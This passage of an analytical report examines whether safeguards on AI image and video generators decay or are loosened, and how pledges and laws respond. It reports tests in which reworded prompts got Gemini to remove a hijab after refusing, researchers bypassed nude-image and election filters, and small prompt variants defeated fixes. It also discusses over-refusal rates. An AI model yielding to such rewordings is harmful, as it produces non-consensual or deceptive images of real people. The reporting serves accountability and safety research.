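The Guardian tested a different kind of edit in October. Its reporter gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so at once, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). Gemini first refused, saying it could not remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but produced a picture of the woman with her hair uncovered when the reporter reworded the request. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. ChatGPT and Grok refused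 to remove a woman's dress, though Grok offered a less explicit alternative. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment.

These results suggest that the filters worked as designed but that the design was too narrow. X's January restriction covered revealing clothing such as bikinis, so Grok could remove a hijab without breaking it. OpenAI's written rules are broader and forbid editing a picture of any real person without consent. But ChatGPT has no way to verify consent and appears to block only edits that expose the body. Only Gemini's filter clearly failed, because Gemini's output violated a rule it had already stated.

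Later that month, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had got past OpenAI's and Google's filters on nude images, and that newer models were even more vulnerable than older ones. Norden and Harris (2026) found in *The Second AI Election* that testers could easily bypass the election safeguards of six popular AI models.

| Date | Tester | Generator | What got through | Company's response | Retest after a claimed fix |
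|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Mindgard | ChatGPT | Nude images, some with public figures' faces | OpenAI said it had solved the problem | Nude deepfakes still possible in June |
| June 2026 | Mindgard, reported by the BBC | ChatGPT | Gore and sexual violence that nobody requested | OpenAI announced new measures | Small variations still worked, according to Mindgard |
| July 2026 | Mindgard, reported by Axios | Grok | Nudity and gore from an inexplicit prompt | None | No fix announced; Axios's own attempts failed |
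| Spring and October 2026 | Brennan Center | Six generators | Fake election images | OpenAI switched to cartoons for some requests | ChatGPT's cartoons were consistent, but a follow-up request could undo them |
| October 2026 | The Guardian | ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini | Removal of religious dress | All three declined to comment | No fix announced |

### Decay, or a weakness from the start?

Strictly speaking, a filter decays if it lets through more of the same requests on the same generator than it used to. Greene and two co-authors ran the longest regular test of an OpenAI generator, on DALL·E 3 in 2024, and it showed no such decay.

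Sora's problem with false news almost certainly existed from the first day. NewsGuard measured it two weeks after launch, and OpenAI had described the cause in its system card. Filters that ignore religious dress probably had that gap at launch too. Nobody has reported a time when ChatGPT or Grok consistently refused edits to religious dress, and the images Grok posted on X in early January already included women whose hijabs it had removed.

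The evidence on fake election pictures suggests decay more strongly, but it is limited. ChatGPT refused a ballot-stuffing request reported by Michigan Public in 2024, and by the spring of 2026 it was occasionally making realistic election fakes. A single refusal is a poor baseline, however, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* had already reported tests in which ChatGPT produced election disinformation months earlier. OpenAI also changed its generator and its rules on real people between 2024 and 2026, so any increase could reflect a change of product or policy.

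The Brennan Center's retest is better evidence of decline because it reused the Center's earlier prompts. Ahmed and Doyle concluded that major models were "more willing than ever" to create fake election images. But companies update their generators often, so a worse result in October could come from a new model rather than a weakened filter. NewsGuard reported 80% for OpenAI's image generator that month, the same figure as for Sora a year earlier, but the products and claims were different.

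Kern reports that newer models are more vulnerable, which suggests that protection can weaken even if no one loosens a filter. A more capable generator can follow more roundabout instructions, including some that the filters have not encountered before. Its pictures are also more convincing, a risk that OpenAI acknowledged in its system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5. Even if the failure rate stays at 1%, the pictures that get through may do more damage than those that got through two years earlier.

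A filter also protects less as users share ways around it, even if its code has not changed. Once somebody posts a working method, people who could never have found it themselves can use it. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, quoted by TechCentral.ie, called the contest between developers and attackers a "cat-and-mouse game". Companies sometimes catch up, as OpenAI may have done with the Zelensky lookalike, but Mindgard's experience with ChatGPT suggests that they often block the reported version of a method and leave close variants working. According to the TechCentral.ie article, the British government's AI safety institute has found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it has tested.

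Outsiders will find it hard to separate these explanations while products change so quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for Images 2.6. The company used the same set of hostile prompts to compare Images 2.0 with 2.5. If it reran that set every few months and published the number of failures as well as the percentages, outsiders could tell whether its filters were getting weaker.

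## Why do companies loosen safeguards, and is loosening a broken promise?

OpenAI defends loosening as part of a cautious release, in which a company starts with strict limits, watches how people use the product and then relaxes the limits that prove unnecessary. Critics attribute the same changes to competition for users and revenue. The evidence for a commercial motive is strongest for xAI, where former employees described one, and mostly circumstantial for OpenAI and Google.

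### Gradual release as a way to learn

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AI will develop. If very powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, companies would learn little from experience with today's systems and should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to need. OpenAI says it took this approach when it first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects steady improvement, with companies learning from each system how to handle the next. On this view, a company that keeps a system in the laboratory learns less about misuse and gives the public less time to adapt.

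Some evidence supports this view. In an earlier account of its language models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took "different forms than we feared most". If image generators are similar, some launch-day restrictions will target the wrong kinds of misuse, and strict early limits reduce the damage while staff find out which restrictions matter.

Sam Altman made a related argument about Sora in October 2025. According to Field, he expected rival video generators with "none of our safeguards" to appear soon and wanted to use the time before then to teach people that realistic video might be fake. This is a reason to release early, but it doesn't help a company decide which limit to lift or when.

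Companies also learn lessons unrelated to safety from a gradual release. When it ended DALL·E 2's waitlist, OpenAI (2022) said artists' feedback had inspired a tool that extends a picture beyond its borders. Even a company that cared only about improving its product might therefore release it gradually.

### Jang's case against blanket refusals

In March 2025, Joanne Jang, who had written OpenAI's May 2022 update on DALL·E 2, defended the looser rules for ChatGPT's images. She wanted OpenAI to concentrate on preventing real-world harm instead of using blanket refusals, which reject a whole subject, such as all public figures, because some requests about it are harmful.

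Her first reason was that OpenAI's employees keep discovering uses they had never imagined, so they should not decide what other people may make. She also argued that people overlook what is lost through inaction, because they can easily picture someone using a meme to hurt people but never see the harmless memes that a ban prevented.

Some refusals were insulting. The model used to reject requests to make a person heavier or to make their eyes "look more Asian", which implied that those features were offensive. Jang also opposed a total ban on swastikas because they have educational uses, but she accepted stricter rules for people under 18.

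Willison (2025) welcomed the essay because he felt San Francisco's cultural values had been "pushed on the entire world" when OpenAI had the only models worth using.

Jang's argument is most convincing for pictures of imaginary people. A real person shown in a picture has a better claim to decide than OpenAI's staff or the user, but Jang's opt-out list leaves the choice to the user until that person objects. An opt-in rule, like the one OpenAI later chose for Sora 2, would also have spared the company from judging who was "important enough" to protect.

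Jang argued that updating a policy in response to real-world feedback "isn't failure". That is reasonable, but it only partly describes what OpenAI did. The company had almost three years of experience with DALL·E, but it applied the looser rule to a new and more capable generator on the first day, before the public had used it. By the gradual-release argument, it would have been better to start with the old rule and relax it later.

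### The cost of refusing too much

DALL·E 2's block on face uploads hindered the surgeon and film-makers mentioned in the email that Nono.MA reproduced, though none of them was trying to deceive anyone.

Similar complaints are common. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) examined Reddit discussions of moderation in generative AI tools. Users reported that the tools generally blocked malicious requests, but they were often frustrated by wrongful blocks and the poor support that followed. According to the University of Chicago's summary, the study drew on over a thousand posts, and fiction writers complained that the tools blocked violence in historical or fantasy stories. Reddit posts are a biased sample because few people post about a request that went through normally, and those who got away with a malicious one have reason to keep quiet.

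Even an accurate filter can block more harmless videos than unsafe ones. In OpenAI's tests, Sora 2's filters for sexual content using a real person's likeness blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos and 2.4% of harmless ones. If one video in a hundred were unsafe, the filters would block about 98 unsafe videos and 238 harmless ones out of every 10,000 videos, so about seven in ten refusals would be mistakes. The real proportion could be lower if the harmless videos OpenAI tested were unusually similar to unsafe ones.

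Users notice these mistakes quickly. Six days after Sora 2's launch, Altman said that users were already calling the app "way too restrictive" and that OpenAI would "find ways to allow more over time". Two days later, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without a violation error.

The person shown in a deepfake may not be a customer or even know that the picture exists. A company that relies on user feedback will therefore hear more about filters that are too strict than about filters that are too loose.

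### Competition, growth and paying customers

The most direct evidence of a commercial motive concerns Grok. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees. It reports that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. As part of the push for popularity, xAI rolled back its guardrails on sexual material and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. The Independent adds that xAI allegedly asked some employees to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with disturbing content.

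A later report also suggests that sexual content mattered to xAI's business. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relayed a claim that "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Herald Business traced the claim to two former employees, who may have grievances, who spoke to The Information, a technology publication. The figure includes adult role-play chats as well as pictures and videos, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic involved real people. If the figure is roughly right, a strict filter on all sexual content would have put much of Grok's use at risk.

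The commercial explanation for OpenAI's March 2025 change is an inference. The Decoder pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and that American companies faced political pressure to moderate less. Both could have influenced OpenAI, but Jang's essay mentions neither.

The order of events is weak evidence for AI Engineering's suggestion that competition from Seedance 2.0 led Sora to accept photographs of people. WDWNT's *ByteDance Improving IP Safeguards in AI Model* dates Seedance's launch to 12 February 2026. Sora reportedly still rejected photographs with faces on 26 January and accepted them by 23 March. Seedance was out for the last 39 of those 56 days, so a change on a random day in that period would have had a 70% chance of coming after the launch.

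Two other facts count against Seedance as the main cause. Altman announced four months before Seedance 2.0 came out that he intended to allow more, so the rival could explain when the change happened but not why OpenAI wanted to allow more. ByteDance had also suspended Seedance's global launch by mid-March (CnTechPost, *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash*, 2026), about a week before OpenAI's new safety page.

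Sora's own decline is a more plausible commercial reason. IntuitionLabs reports that downloads fell 45% in January 2026, to 1.2 million, and consumer spending fell to $367,000 from $540,000 in December. By the time OpenAI was closing the product, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on one leaderboard of video generators, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI had good reason to make the app more attractive, though nobody there seems to have cited the decline as the reason for accepting photographs.

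Altman said in October 2025 that profit was "not in my top 10 concerns". But invideo's *Sora 2* (2026), a timeline from a company that sells video tools, says OpenAI called free use "completely unsustainable" and began charging for extra videos 32 days after launch.

Companies that sell unmarked output see commercial value in it, but that does not necessarily mean they loosened a safeguard to earn more. The first Sora's $200 plan offered downloads without a watermark from the start. *OpenAI has finally released Sora* (2024) reports that the plan also offered sharper videos of up to 20 seconds, so it is unclear which feature subscribers were paying for. In August 2026 Google gave ordinary users the option to create output without a visible mark, which it had reserved for its most expensive plan. Google may have wanted to keep up with ChatGPT, which adds no visible mark by default, but that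 is also an inference.

### Four tests for a justified loosening

If a company loosens a safeguard because of what it has learned, it should be able to publish the evidence before making the change. It should also replace any protection that people still need, tell users about the change, and reverse it if serious harm follows.

| Change | Evidence published beforehand | Replacement protection | Notice | Reversed after harm |
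|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 accepts faces, September 2022 | Partly: a general violation rate in May | Stronger filters and misuse detection | Email to users | No reversal known |
| ChatGPT depicts public figures, March 2025 | Test results only on the day of the change | Opt-out and content filters | Addendum and Jang's essay | Only for some election scenes |
| Sora accepts photographs of people, by March 2026 | No error rates | Attestation, stricter filters, watermark on shared videos | Safety page | Sora closed too soon to tell |
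| xAI relaxes limits on sexual material | None known | None known | Former employees disclosed it | Partly, after public outcry |

Announcing the change is the weakest of these tests, because a company seeking more users also wants them to know what they can now do. A replacement safeguard is better evidence if it protects the same people. Evidence published before the change is the most useful, because outsiders can still object and a company that only wants growth has little reason to publish it. OpenAI came closest to providing this with DALL·E 2, but the rate it published in May covered violations of every kind, with no separate figure for edits to faces.

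A reversal is harder to interpret, since a company may reverse course to avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example of the intended process. The company paused internal access to a long-running AI model after failures that its tests had missed, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. But pausing a tool used only by employees is easier than taking a popular feature away from customers.

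Failing the tests doesn't prove a commercial motive. A company may have learned something useful and simply not published it.

### When does loosening break a promise?

A company can loosen a safeguard for commercial reasons and still keep its promise. OpenAI had always presented the first Sora's limit on uploads of people as temporary, so lifting it after improving the protections would have kept the company's word even if OpenAI only wanted more subscribers. Google promised that its SynthID mark would always stay, so it would break that promise if it stopped adding the mark, even for an excellent reason.

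In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI promised to study how people used the model and to adjust its balance between safety and creativity. Given this argument for gradual release, a reader could fairly expect later changes to the temporary limits to depend on what OpenAI learned. If OpenAI accepted photographs mainly to stop the fall in downloads, it kept to its wording about launch but not to the reason it had given for the limits.

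xAI's case is simpler. Its rule against undressing real people remained in place. If the company relaxed the filters that enforced that rule, as the former employees' account suggests, it broke its promise without changing the text.

### What makes companies tighten?

Companies have responded to complaints with new restrictions within days, though some groups waited longer than others. The table measures time from each product's launch, except for Grok, where it measures from the day X and xAI began investigating.

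| Who complained | Product | First announced response | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights holders | Sora 2 | More control over characters promised | 3 |
| Instagram users, a union and a talent agency | Muse Image | Feature withdrawn | 3 |
| Disney and Paramount | Seedance 2.0 | Stronger safeguards promised | At most 4 |
| Cameo owners | Sora 2 | Written restrictions on use | 5 |
| Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate | Sora 2 | Videos of King paused | 16 |
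| Bryan Cranston and his union | Sora 2 | Stronger guardrails announced | 20 |
| People undressed on X | Grok | Paywall, then a direct restriction | 12, then 17 |

OpenAI and ByteDance both responded quickly to film studios. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported on 16 February that ByteDance was rushing to add safeguards after letters from Disney and Paramount. The dispute continued despite this promise, and on 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In March, Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) confirmed that ByteDance had suspended the global release.

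Some critics thought OpenAI had planned its quick retreat on copyright. The Decoder suggested that the company may have been testing public reaction, and *The Fixer's Dilemma* rejected the idea that the change was iteration. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, denied in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) that the launch was a press stunt, and said OpenAI had consulted rights holders both before and after the release. That weakens any claim that OpenAI had to launch to learn there would be an outcry, though Altman suggested it had surprised him.

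Legal power probably speeds up a response, but it doesn't explain every case in the table. Cameo owners had no studio behind them and waited only five days, perhaps because the app depended on people sharing their likenesses. Some fixes are also easier than others. It is easier for a filter to block the words "South Park" than to recognise every actor who has not consented. The families of Robin Williams and the comedian George Carlin also complained to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025), but the 16 October announcement of the pause named only King.

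The Grok figures make xAI look better than it should, because The Verge showed in August 2025, about five months before the January restrictions, that the tool would depict Taylor Swift undressed. The first restriction was also narrow, since people could still generate pictures in the standalone app without paying, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

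Regulators may have influenced X before they reached any decision. Ofcom opened its investigation two days before X announced the direct restriction, but @Grok was already posting far fewer sexualised pictures by then, so the investigation can't have been the only cause. Formal action took much longer. Canada's privacy commissioner took 147 days to reach a finding, and the two state lawsuits covered in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026) came 313 days after X's announcement.

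## Do public pledges and laws make safeguards last longer?

Public pledges have done little to keep safeguards on image and video generators in place, because companies could sign them without accepting deadlines, outside checks or penalties. Laws have done more. The European Union now requires generators to put hidden marks in their output and to have working protections against undressing real people. But in most countries companies still decide whether to put a logo on a video, block public figures or accept a photograph of a stranger.

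### Three pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, but Midjourney and xAI never did. In the commitment on AI-generated media, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), signatories agreed to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio and visual content. They also agreed to develop tools to recognise content made by their own systems and to work with other companies on a shared technical framework.

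The commitments had large gaps. They set no deadline, didn't require companies to let the public use the tools, and covered only systems introduced after a company had its watermark ready. In July they applied to models more powerful than the best then available, with DALL·E 2 as the benchmark for images. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a company could release a cheaper, weaker generator unmarked and still meet the commitments.

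The unmarked videos from Sora's API seem to conflict with the pledge, because Sora 2 was OpenAI's most advanced video model and OpenAI already used C2PA metadata. OpenAI could reply that it had promised to develop marks, not to put one in every file.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to develop technology to reduce the risk, assess their models, look for deceptive content on their platforms and tell the public what they were doing. The accord did not set a failure rate that would count as a breach.

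Tests of the signatories' generators that year, such as those by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, were not encouraging. The accord may have prompted Stability AI's four weeks of heavy blocking around the US election, but the company doesn't seem to have explained the blocking, and dozens of other countries also voted that year.

The White House announced another set of voluntary commitments, on image-based sexual abuse, in September 2024. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source training data responsibly, to test their models repeatedly for sexually abusive images, and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate. Wang and colleagues consider this pledge better designed than the 2023 one because it gave companies different duties according to their role. Nobody seems to have scored how well the companies carried out the pledge. Mindgard's nude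 deepfakes, made with ChatGPT in 2026, showed that OpenAI's protections had failed, but not that OpenAI had broken its promise to test them.

### Sixteen companies, 30 questions

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had robust watermarking for visual content. They searched each company's own documents up to 31 December 2024 and ignored journalism, leaks and outside tests. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

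Companies met an average of 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did best by far on watermarking, averaging 92%, but averaged only 23% on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

The 92% average for watermarking is inflated. Eight of the 16 companies, including Anthropic and Cohere, received full marks by default because their main models did not produce images or audio. The other eight averaged about 84%, with six scoring 100%, Stability AI 75% and Apple zero.

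The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in only 38% of image generators, compared with 84% for the White House signatories. Most of that gap comes from the choice of companies, because the signatories are mainly large developers and the audit included many small apps. Among the audited developers that ran their own models, the share was 80%.

The two studies also accepted different evidence. Wang and colleagues gave credit if a company's documents showed that a tool existed, whereas the Maastricht team looked for marks in images it had generated itself. A company's documents are unlikely to reveal that it has a watermark but leaves it out of one product, as OpenAI did with Sora's API.

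Companies could also earn the point for a detection tool before the public could use it. OpenAI received credit for a tool that estimated whether an image came from DALL·E 3, and Google for SynthID. OpenAI released its public checking tool 17 months after the scoring ended, and Google opened its detector to everyone after 21 months. The standard wasn't entirely consistent either. Meta got the point for detection tools because it mentioned building them, but Apple got none for labelling images because it had only said it intended to.

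None of this shows whether the pledge changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that, some months after signing a pledge, companies publish a report on what they did for each commitment. Repeated reports would also help outsiders see whether a safeguard had lasted, which a single score can't show.

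### Hidden marks become a duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers to put hidden, machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, video, audio and text, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A provider is the company offering an AI system under its own name. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, though the law takes cost and technical limits into account. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

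The Act requires anyone who uses a generator professionally to put visible labels on deepfakes. An advertising agency that publishes a realistic fake video of a mayor must label it so that viewers can tell it is fake without special software. Someone who makes the same video for fun and posts it on social media has no such duty, because the Act doesn't cover personal use. The generator's maker must add the hidden mark in both cases but needn't add a visible one, so Sora's moving logo would have remained voluntary.

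The Act does deal with one weakness the Maastricht audit found. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the marking duty applies to the finished app or website, not the model underneath it. A small company that builds an app on somebody else's model must therefore mark the app's output, even if the model's developer supplies no watermark. Releasing the software as open source doesn't exempt the company.

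Before the duty took effect, lawmakers postponed the deadline for existing systems from 2 August to 2 December 2026. New systems still had to comply from August. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027 for existing systems, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, while members of the European Parliament preferred 2 November 2026, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the four extra months as time for providers to adapt without disrupting the market.

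The labelling duty never applied to Sora. Because Sora was on the market before August, it had until December to comply, and OpenAI had scheduled its API to close in September. The law also does not require anyone to label content generated before 2 August. It is too early to measure compliance among the remaining generators because the extra time to comply ended only on 2 December.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed it, according to the European Commission (2026). OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs had signed the part for providers. xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI were not on the list.

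Signing this code has consequences that the White House pledge lacked. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way, and may receive more requests for information. xAI's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean it refuses to mark its images.

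### The ban on undressing people

The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect the day the extra time for marking ended, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

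The ban applies to general-purpose generators as well as apps designed for undressing people. A provider breaks it if two conditions are met:

1. Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes to the system.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The European Union's explanatory text lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and finished images, and detecting abuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them.

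These conditions make it harder for a company to let a filter weaken. A filter that was adequate at launch may become inadequate when users share a way around it or competitors develop a better one. The provider can't simply blame users who evade the filter, as X and xAI did in January 2026. A regulator could also cite the rival chatbots that refused Reuters' prompts as evidence of what is technically possible.

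However, the ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok. The explanatory text excludes partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts, so the ban usually wouldn't cover a realistic picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini. X's January pledge covered bikinis and other revealing clothing, but that wider protection remains voluntary under this law. Rules against removing a hijab or putting someone in a humiliating but non-sexual video also remain voluntary. Other laws, such as privacy laws, may still protect the person shown.

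The consent rule requires more than the attestations that OpenAI accepted for photographs in Sora. The provider of a system meant to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, so a box ticked by somebody else would probably not be enough.

Which regulator enforces the rules depends partly on who made the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that its AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These should include ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, whether Grok is used on X or in its own app. National authorities supervise most other systems, including small apps built on another company's model. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of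 the European Parliament warned in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

### Rules in the United States and China

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it by seven months. It covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in each file, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects their own generators' output. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From January 2027, large platforms must also check for provenance data and tell users about any they find, and must not knowingly remove it.

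The detector requirement seems to have had an uneven start. Indicator and WITNESS checked 13 companies that August and could find no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Some of the seven may have been too small for the law to cover, so this doesn't show how many were breaking it.

The federal Take It Down Act regulates the publication and removal of intimate images but doesn't require AI generators to refuse prompts for them. It became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This deadline replaces vaguer promises to act quickly. Sora's app closed 23 days before the removal requirement took effect.

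China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go further on visible marks. Providers must put a visible label on AI-generated images and video that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. But a user can ask for a copy without the visible label if the provider has explained the user's responsibilities and keeps a record for at least six months. OpenAI and Google sold similar unmarked downloads to their highest-paying customers, but China's rules also require the provider to be able to trace who asked.

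| Law | In force | Safeguard it makes compulsory | What it leaves voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: marking | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems | Machine-readable marks | A visible mark added by the generator |
| EU AI Act: nudification ban | 2 December 2026 | Protection against realistic intimate images without consent | Blocks on revealing clothing and most other uses of a likeness |
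| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Hidden disclosure, optional visible mark, free detector | Showing the visible mark by default |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2025; removal duty from 19 May 2026 | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | The generator's filters; removal of non-sexual deepfakes |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and metadata | Invisible watermarks, which the rules only encourage |

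None of these laws requires staged access, a general block on public figures or a ban on uploading photographs of people. Those are the safeguards that OpenAI most clearly loosened.

### Have companies changed products because of a law?

The best evidence that a law made a difference is a restriction that a company applies only where the law requires it, because the company's behaviour elsewhere shows what it would otherwise have chosen. In January 2026, X blocked some versions of Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, but only where such images were illegal. In August 2026, Google let users switch off Gemini's visible watermark except in countries that require one.

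Chatbot text offers similar evidence. OpenAI announced in October that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the European Union, where the new marking duty covers text. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, as the duty took effect, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models. The timing strongly suggests that the law was the reason.

It is harder to tell what caused improvements that companies introduced worldwide. OpenAI added SynthID to its images less than three months before the EU and California rules began, but said it did so because metadata often goes missing. Meta released a detector for its own images in the summer of 2026. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the detector as part of work that Meta had been doing since February 2024. That work began before the AI Act came into force but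 after EU negotiators had agreed on its main terms, so Meta may have been preparing for it.

Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy in Europe, also warns that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people. Meta has a commercial interest in fewer obligations, but the concern is reasonable. A visible label is useful only if viewers understand it, and different national rules could produce several labels with the same meaning.

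Laws may also encourage companies to do no more than the minimum. Google made its visible mark optional 12 days after the EU and California rules took effect. Neither set of rules requires a generator to show a visible mark by default. Google may have planned the change anyway, but once a law specifies which mark is required, a company can more easily defend dropping one that isn't.

### Suing a company over its own promise

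Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against companies for deceptive practices, including false promises they made voluntarily. A statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices.

The FTC has used this power against technology companies. In 2014 Snapchat settled charges that it had falsely promised that users' messages would disappear. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled charges that it had falsely told users it would not use face recognition unless they turned it on. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, along with some of the photos.

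Virginia's lawsuit over X's January pledge is the clearest attempt to enforce a public pledge about an image or video generator, and the case is still pending. OpenAI's statement that all Sora videos carry C2PA metadata was also specific enough for a regulator to check against the files, but its promise about public figures was too vague for that kind of check.

Deception law has weaknesses as a way to make safeguards last. It protects customers from being misled, but the person in a deepfake may never have used the product or read the company's promise. It also punishes false statements rather than changes of policy, so a regulator will usually have no deception to punish if a company announces that it will drop a watermark next month. The threat of a lawsuit may also persuade companies to promise less.

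A settlement can last much longer than the original promise, though. Snapchat's order barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' privacy and required an independent professional to monitor its privacy programme for 20 years. A similar 20-year order from a court or regulator would require the maker of an image generator to keep proving that its safeguards worked, over a period far longer than any product covered here has existed.
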